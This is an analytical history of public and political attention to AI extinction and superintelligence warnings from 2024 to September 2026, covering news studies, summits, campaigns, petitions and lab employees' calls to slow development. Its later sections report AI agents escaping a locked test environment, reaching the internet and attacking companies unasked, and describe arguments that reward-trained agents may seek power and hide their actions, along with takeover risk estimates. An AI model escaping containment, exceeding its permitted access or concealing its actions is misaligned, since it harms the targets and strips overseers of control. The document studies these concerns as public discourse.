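The decline is harder to measure than the rise because accounts of it give impressions rather than counts. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) argues that extinction scenarios looked increasingly far-fetched as people got used to the limits and frustrations of real AI tools. It appeared in May, the week that Ilya Sutskever, the last influential OpenAI leader known to question the company's haste, left his job. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* argues that the technology industry's practical and profitable vision of AI drowned out the warnings. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, describes an "AI panic" that peaked and then fell.

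Weiss-Blatt is a critic of the extinction warnings and had reason to welcome their decline, but other critics also noticed a lull in retrospect. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a "dramatic resurgence" in 2025 of claims about existential risk, which implies that such claims had become less common before then.

The summits that followed Bletchley suggest that governments' attention moved away from safety. In Seoul, in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, although 16 companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. France dropped "safety" from the name and held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. Its themes included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about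 opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. India called the next meeting, in February 2026, the "AI Impact Summit".

Host countries set summit agendas to suit themselves, and France had an AI industry to promote. The change therefore shows more about what governments wanted to discuss than about what the public was thinking.

California's bill SB 1047 is more ambiguous. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and made them liable if they failed to. Startups, investors and some academics objected that it would stifle innovation and discourage companies from releasing models for others to build on. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said it singled out models for their size and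 cost, whether or not they were used for risky purposes, and called for rules based on evidence.

The argument over costs fits the third stage of Downs's model, and Techdirt treats the veto as part of a backlash against the warnings. But both houses of California's legislature had voted for a law against AI catastrophes, which would have been hard to imagine in 2021, and a year after the veto Newsom signed a milder one. The veto shows that opponents had become better organised, not that people had lost interest.

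### Whether the press inflated the subject

Critics have accused journalists both of repeating AI companies' promises and of exaggerating the danger. Nielsen mainly makes the first criticism in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cites a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. He acknowledges that most of this research predates the generative AI boom.

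Vicsek and her co-authors looked for hype in 208 articles from the same three American newspapers and found little. Grand promises were rare and usually took up only a sentence or two. Disappointment with AI's failures was more common. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and only a few articles mentioned a threat to human existence.

Their results still partly support Nielsen. The newspapers were cautious overall, but their tone depended heavily on whom reporters cited. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of those that cited nobody with a stake.

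The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen. They examined the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, and found that journalists often treated the spread of AI as inevitable but its outcome as uncertain. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães rejects the claim that journalism has systematically hyped AI, but argues that making AI seem inevitable served the interests of large technology companies.

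Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) found a more favourable tone in a larger study, *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*. They analysed 24,827 articles about language models and judged them mostly neutral to positive, though more reserved on regulation and security. However, 3,076 of the articles, about one in eight, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mainly distribute press releases, so the sample probably makes the news look more favourable to AI than it was.

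*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the most useful figures on the charge that journalists exaggerated the danger. The researchers used an OpenAI model to list and classify the harms in English-language news from 27 countries. Among 16,312 articles that reported harms, 50.6 percent mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks, including loss of control. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent). Existential risks appeared in fewer than 3 percent of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers started with.

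The model put about 15 percent of the harms in a test sample into a clearly wrong category, and the count gives a *Time* cover the same weight as a passing mention. Even so, 3 percent is hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's account of a media "flood" of doomsaying.

These studies cover very different periods:

| Study | Material | Period | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | 0 |
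| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 news sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | 6 |
| University of Manchester | Three newspapers in three countries | June 2020 to September 2023 | 10 |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion pieces | 2000 to October 2023 | 11 |
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 articles on language models | January 2018 to November 2023 | 12 |
| Allaham and colleagues | 16,312 articles on harms from AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | 23 |

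The strongest evidence that journalists were cautious comes from a year when AI was relatively out of fashion and ChatGPT did not yet exist, so it does not show that they avoided hype in 2023. Only one of the samples extends into 2024, and its 7.2 percent is an average over almost three years. Journalists probably wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT and gave extinction a small share of that coverage. The people who built the technology were supplying the warnings, so journalists did not have to invent them.

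### The distraction argument

Even a little talk of extinction might do harm if it takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who agreed were concerned about problems such as biased software, disinformation and lost jobs. In early 2024, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

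Some critics suspect that the distraction helped the companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the heads of large AI firms with those of tobacco companies. It suggests that the AI executives probably never conspired, but saw the power of the extinction story and used it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* repeated the distraction argument in December 2025, citing the technology industry critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff on the power that a few companies were accumulating.

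The argument relies on Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that problems compete for limited public attention. But an alarming story about one danger of AI could also make people more alert to its others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested which happens in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

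Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, depending on their group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

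Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and a less certain 0.12 in the third, so they did not make people dismiss those harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

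One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, so it may have been due to chance.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not stop people from worrying about bias or jobs. They cannot show whether such headlines take up newspaper space, parliamentary time or research money, which is what many critics complained about. A subject can lose space without people worrying about it less, as happened with climate change during the pandemic.

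The news studies fill part of this gap, and they offer little evidence for the critics' view. Concern about fraud and other present misuse contributed heavily to the rise in alarm on the English-language sites. In Sweden, attention to short-term risks grew most, and worldwide, seven times as many articles mentioned societal risks as existential ones. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models. The critics' best example is Bletchley, where three of the four opening sessions on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the other with harm to society.

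### How much attention was left by the end of 2024

The news sites that Ryazanov and his co-authors studied published about 2.5 articles a month that mentioned AGI before ChatGPT, and about 16.7 a month in the six months after it. If they continued to write about AI as often as in early 2023, how much of this rise they kept depends on how far AGI's share of the coverage fell:

| AGI's share of AI articles, compared with early 2023 | Articles a month | Share of the rise kept |
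|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.7 | 100% |
| Half | 8.3 | 41% |
| A quarter | 4.2 | 12% |

The share would have had to fall by 85 percent for attention to return to its old baseline. The accounts of 2024 suggest a substantial but smaller decline, so a reasonable guess is that between a tenth and two-fifths of the rise remained. The true figure may be near the bottom of that range, because the early 2023 average includes quiet months and misses the coverage of the extinction statement. Articles that mention AGI are only a rough substitute for articles about superintelligence.

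According to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" were growing steadily before a sudden jump in June 2025. Some of these searches must have come from companies and students with more ordinary concerns than extinction, but the steady growth suggests that some public interest lasted.

More of the change lasted in government than in the press. Britain and the United States had set up institutes to test advanced models, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, included special duties for developers of the most capable ones. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The following month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but its staff continued to test frontier models.

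## Superintelligence as a product and a campaign, 2025 to August 2026

Warnings about superintelligence had been losing influence for about a year when two groups with opposite aims adopted the term. AI companies announced that they were building superintelligence, which helped them attract investors and researchers. Campaigners repeated these announcements to the public and asked governments to ban its development.

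### A goal for companies

OpenAI had set up a team in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence, and after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. In 2025 executives began to present superintelligence as their main goal. Sam Altman wrote in June that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. At the end of that month Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, whom he had hired as part of a $14.3 billion investment in Wang's company, Scale AI. Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team in November, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would stay under human control.

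Companies meant different things by "superintelligence". Zuckerberg wrote in July that it was "now in sight", but the "personal superintelligence" he described would help people reach their goals and be better friends, which a very good assistant could do. Others used the word even more loosely. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told a Harvard audience in November that superintelligence had existed for thousands of years as collective systems, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay, used it for AI that would strengthen democracy, and said that companies' claims of superintelligence "often feel like code for making us all unemployed". The word was therefore losing its precise meaning well before President Trump applied it to all AI.

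Few people searched for superintelligence. Exploding Topics, which sells data on search trends, reports on its page *Ai superintelligence* that searches for "AI superintelligence" grew 3,233 percent over the two years to about September 2025. The volume at the end was only 2,900, so it must have started at about 87. That phrase is narrower than the word alone, but "superintelligence" did not make Google's list of top trending searches for 2025 either. People were looking for AI products they could use. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's AI assistant, Gemini, came first worldwide on that list and the Chinese company DeepSeek came sixth.

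### "AI 2027" and the disappointment of August 2025

The first warning about superintelligence to attract wide attention in 2025 was "AI 2027", a scenario published in April by the AI Futures Project, a small Californian research group. It describes month by month how AI agents might take over AI research and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, humanity dies out. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI a year earlier because he thought it was neglecting safety. According to a post by the group about the reaction, almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with two of its authors. Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read the scenario.

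*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found that coverage of AI in general rose around major AI developments in October 2024 and January 2025, then gradually declined towards the middle of 2025. The study classed 18.3 percent of the headlines as positive and 5.1 percent as negative, and those with a strong slant leaned towards opportunities rather than risks. The five main themes included healthcare and business, education and research, and two kinds of financial news, and none was danger. Headlines leave out much of what articles say, and a single year of data cannot show what level of coverage was normal. But these figures do not suggest that the scenario or Meta's new labs turned AI news as a whole towards superintelligence.

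OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had compared it to having an expert with a doctorate on call, but many users found it only modestly better than the models they already had. Talk of a bubble spread quickly that month after Altman said that investors were overexcited about AI and a widely reported MIT study found that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from their generative AI projects.

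Two of Trump's advisers concluded that predictions of imminent superintelligence had proved wrong. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no single model had improved itself and left the others behind. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

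They had some evidence. "AI 2027" forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65 percent on a test of basic computer tasks and 85 percent on a test of fixing software. A commenter quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique of the scenario, gives the actual results as 60 percent on the first in early August and 67 percent on the second for one leading model with simple tools. Progress was slower than forecast but had not stopped. Sacks was also right that several companies remained close together.

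Both statements predicted the idea's future poorly. A book predicting human extinction reached the bestseller lists the following month, and a petition to prohibit superintelligence gathered tens of thousands of signatures in the autumn. By June 2026, Anthropic was warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. One disappointing release had lowered expectations for a few weeks, but it did not make the companies give up on superintelligence or reassure the people who feared it.

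### A bestseller for one week

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent two decades trying to make superintelligence safe before campaigning against building it.

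The book entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list at number 8, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), and the combined print and e-book list at number 7. A week later it was not among the 15 books on the hardcover list, as reproduced in LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025).

Sales figures from BookScan, which collects them from American shops, show how small the peak was. The book missed the hardcover nonfiction top ten for its launch week, which Publishers Weekly (2025) published. In ninth place was a collection of essays by the historian David McCullough. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) gives that book's sales as 15,205 in total by the end of the following week, of which 5,988 were in that second week. McCullough's book therefore sold at most 9,217 copies in the week that Yudkowsky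 and Soares's came out, and theirs sold fewer. The next week theirs was outside the top 25, so it sold fewer than 3,694. Kamala Harris's memoir sold 170,124 in the same seven days. (The *Times* could still rank the book eighth because it lists cookbooks and advice books separately, and they took up half of BookScan's top ten.)

Even this peak owed a good deal to organised supporters. In a newsletter the next spring, MIRI (2026) thanked them and said the book might never have become a *New York Times* bestseller without their help. It also asked them to do the same for *The AI Doc*, a documentary due in cinemas on 26 March. When a movement times its purchases for the greatest effect, first-week sales are better evidence of its size than of wider interest.

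The interviews probably reached far more people than the book. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that the authors' appearances on podcasts and news programmes had drawn millions of views. It also said that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence in covering the AI industry, but it offered no count to support this. MIRI acknowledged that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book brought in. The appeal raised just over $1.8 million from donors. Even with another $1.6 million in matching funds, that was well short of the $6 million target. But MIRI had about seven people working on communications and planned to hire more, so publicity would continue after the book left the bestseller lists.

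### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, places the new statement between the two famous texts of 2023. It demands more than the one-sentence statement on extinction, which only named a priority. But unlike the pause letter, it would let companies keep building ordinary AI. That may have made people who liked using chatbots more willing to sign.

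The signatories were unusually varied. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) named Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton among the first 700. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Coverage was broad too, from Fox News to *The Guardian*. The conservative group Turning Point USA was among those that reported the growing total:

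| Time | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Launch, 22 October 2025 | more than 700 |
| That evening | more than 15,000 |
| Within days | more than 29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety's newsletter | more than 50,000 |
| Future of Life Institute's newsletter | almost 65,000 |
| Undated count on the statement's website | 71,390 |
| 24 March 2026 or later | about 134,000 |

The last figure comes from a Future of Life Institute list of open letters, and the layout makes it slightly unclear which letter the number belongs to. If the figure is right, the statement has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the total on the website included 5,000 names from a petition by another group, Ekō.

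A signature count cannot fall, so fading interest would show only as slower growth. About a tenth of the petition's 134,000 signatures arrived on the first day, and nearly half had arrived by the time of the institute's newsletter. People kept signing after that, so interest in the petition lasted longer than the book's week on the hardcover list. Still, 134,000 is a small number for a petition open to the whole world. In the same month, 53 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

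The companies carried on after the petition, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team two weeks later. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported on launch day that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's previous call.

### Whether the idea serves its builders

Some critics thought such campaigns helped the companies they opposed. Matt O'Shaughnessy had warned in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) that talk of superintelligence could mislead governments. When Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, *The Atlantic* published a rebuttal about the "useful idiots" of AI doom. Martin Kaste included the rebuttal in a reading list for NPR's audience in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*.

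James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, made the case most fully in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He notes that some of the loudest warnings come from people building the technology, such as Altman and Elon Musk. In his account, if AI could end humanity, its makers look like indispensable guardians. They can then justify enormous investment and light regulation, and tell the public that the decisions are too technical and too urgent for democratic debate.

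Repetition, in his account, does much to make superintelligence look inevitable. Experts have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century. He thinks this forecast persists because the date is always near enough to attract investment and distant enough to delay accountability. Money and careers then flow towards superintelligence, which makes it look even more inevitable. Meanwhile, governments write rules for future systems and neglect the warehouse workers whom software already monitors and the moderators traumatised by the material they must watch.

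His best evidence is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that OpenAI put profit ahead of caution when the two conflicted. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* makes the related criticism that the scenario spends most of its length on an arms race with a Chinese company, and so implies that the right Americans should reach superintelligence first.

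O'Sullivan concedes that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later helped policymakers, and that Musk is right to advise caution.

His argument fits the executives much better than the campaigners. MIRI and the October statement demand a law against building superintelligence, and a company that raises money by promising to build it has nothing to gain from such a law. His examples also don't show that the fear brought light regulation. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order put its strictest obligations on the largest models, but the companies he accuses of escaping scrutiny build those models. He himself proposes requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they release a system and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many of the statement's signatories would agree with both proposals. The OpenAI crisis also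 supports the campaigners' case, since they too argue that companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves.

His charge of distraction is harder to dismiss because officials have limited time, even though Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction do not make people worry less about present harms. He is surely right that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money.

### Data centres and a march of 300

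In early 2026 the most visible opposition to AI focused on data centres. Residents in many parts of the United States were fighting new ones because of electricity bills, water use and noise. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium on building them, and by February legislators in several states, including New York, had proposed pauses of their own.

Data centres, unlike superintelligence in Downs's account, already harm a minority of people who can describe the problem to a reporter. Local politicians can also vote on them. But someone who objects to a data centre because of her electricity bill may never have thought about superintelligence, and would be satisfied if the company built it in another county. These residents were potential allies for campaigners against superintelligence, but also competed with them for space in the news. The same was true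 of people worried about their jobs. In February the research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI agents ruin consumer spending by 2028. It drew millions of views and reportedly pushed down the share prices of some large companies.

The campaign against superintelligence did not yet draw large crowds. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched through King's Cross in London, from OpenAI's office past the offices of Google DeepMind and Meta. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post by SmarterArticles, puts the turnout at around 300 and, like PauseAI, calls the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, said that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last". British marches against nuclear weapons around 1960 drew up to 500 times as many people.

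Polls gave a very different impression. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely American voters, questioned nine days before the march, wanted human oversight of AI and rejected fast and careless development. However, the institute asked them to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and few people will say they favour carelessness. According to SmarterArticles, when Gallup asked Americans in March how much they worried about each of 16 national problems, the list did not include AI. The omission reflects Gallup's choice of questions rather than its respondents' views, but Gallup would probably have included a subject that dominated public conversation.

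### "Pacing the Frontier"

From April the news came mainly from the frontier labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the main events. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The Trump administration, which had been impatient with talk of AI risk, began to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies.

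None of these systems was a superintelligence, but journalists now had incidents to report, whereas the warnings of 2014 and 2023 had mostly been famous people saying they were afraid.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The total grew by 17 percent in five days, far more slowly than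 the October statement's total, but only employees of a few companies could sign.

Who signed the letter mattered more than how many did. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Sutskever; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. People in the industry had long argued about whether to slow AI down. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, identifies that question as a central part of one of the three main debates about AI. In 2023 the heads of the labs had signed a statement that proposed no remedy, but three years later senior people at the labs were asking for a way to slow their own work.

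OpenAI as a company endorsed the effort. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. This wording left OpenAI free to continue at full speed until then. O'Sullivan could fairly see this as another case of builders presenting themselves as guardians. However, the letter also asked for government involvement, which would be an odd request if the signatories were trying to avoid it.

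Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would gain by cooperating. A lab that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and staff to its rivals. To address this, the letter proposed that the government and all the labs prepare together, but it did not commit any lab to slow down in the summer of 2026.

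## The extinction warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. By the following Monday, the heads of three AI companies had agreed that development should slow down, and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. People more senior than Coxon had been giving much the same warning since 2023, but to far smaller audiences.

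### From Tuesday to the following Monday

The week's first big AI story came on Tuesday, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution since 2000. A dispute over credit began at once. The Chinese magazine article *数学在被毁灭？* (中国新闻周刊, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published important progress on related questions the day before. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of stepping up its effort after hearing about their work. He also suspected that its model had learned from unpublished drafts he had put into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied this, but admitted that it could not entirely rule out that users' data had played an indirect role in training.

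Coxon published his posts just after 5 p.m. California time that day. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

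Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, replied 83 minutes later. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening in the next ten years at more than 10 percent. Anthropic was doing what it could, he wrote, but so far it had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton also backed Coxon's account.

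On Wednesday Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit parent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might soon do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He also argued that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions. If companies built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

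In a footnote, Christiano estimated a 4 percent risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year and a 15 percent risk over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. By 17 November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as someone who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, which made his alarm more surprising than a lifelong pessimist's. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the same day that Hubinger's 10 percent estimate was "not unreasonable".

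Politicians responded within a day. Chris Deluzio, a Democratic congressman, called superintelligence an emergency. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked for mandatory safeguards, a testing regime and urgent talks with China. Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

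Mathematics returned to the news on Friday, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in the field, published a declaration. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes their alarm at a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. They objected to companies treating famous problems as tests of their models, and did not warn about extinction. But anyone following the news that week would have learned both that AI could outdo the best mathematicians and that some of its builders feared it would cause human extinction.

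On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that escaped during testing in July had acted as a swarm, attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

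Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training new models throughout. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

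Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." On Sunday Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But in *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Amodei and Coxon agreed only about the danger, since Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and Amodei intended to keep building.

Trump, who was visiting Ireland, blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026). On Monday he used stronger language, including "sick conspiracy" and "Hoax", according to Price's *Donald Trump says attempts to limit AI part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026) and Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). In *Donald Trump’s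 High IQ Hoax* (2026), a newsletter hostile to Trump, Reese counts seven posts about AI in almost ten hours. In one, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

President Trump's day of posts denying the danger probably prolonged the story by giving journalists a reason to keep writing about it. But the posts also encouraged his supporters to treat fear of superintelligence as something their opponents believe, as many of them already treated climate change. Three days later, Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had just endorsed.

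### 169 million views

The size of the audience was the most widely reported fact about Coxon's resignation. These are the counts for his first post:

| Time | Views |
|---|---|
| Overnight, 8–9 September | more than 100 million |
| Afternoon of 10 September | more than 150 million |
| 12 September | 167 million |
| Morning of 13 September | 169 million |

At least 89 percent of the post's views by Sunday had come in the first two days, so it had nearly stopped spreading before Trump called the danger a hoax. By then, politicians, executives and television interviewers were keeping the subject going.

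Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that the posts reached more than 100 million people. That is probably too high, because one person can account for several views. A view also doesn't show that anyone read the post to the end or believed it. View counts are better evidence of how widely X's software distributed the posts, which depends partly on how many early readers replied to or shared them.

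*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

| | Views | Reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | not given |
| Sharma, February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours | about 5,000 |
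| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million in under five days | 164,000 |

Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's and about 169 times as many as Sharma's, but only 33 times as many reposts as Sharma's. About one view in 200 of Sharma's post led to a repost, compared with one in 1,000 for Coxon's. X evidently showed Coxon's post to many people who were less interested in it, or to the same people repeatedly. Reposting is deliberate, so the repost ratio is probably the better guide to how many more people cared. A 33-fold difference is still very large, given that Coxon and Sharma left the same company with similar warnings seven months apart.

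### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg attributes the reaction mainly to the public having turned against data centres. Hardly anyone opposed them when Leike resigned, and polls showed opposition becoming a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, people who resented the industry for raising their electricity bills may have been more willing to believe something worse about it. But more than a thousand lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, well after opinion turned, and their letter caused far less uproar. Hostility to data centres may have enlarged the audience for a warning, but it doesn't explain why this one drew so much more attention.

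Paddo thinks these warnings got more attention because of the replies. When earlier researchers resigned, their colleagues mostly kept quiet, whereas Hubinger agreed in public and gave a number. Readers could dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but Hubinger still led the company's alignment research. His post had 21.8 million views in an early count, more than three times the total for Leike's. The wording also helps explain why the July letter had less effect. Its signatories asked for "technical and governance tools", whereas Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans.

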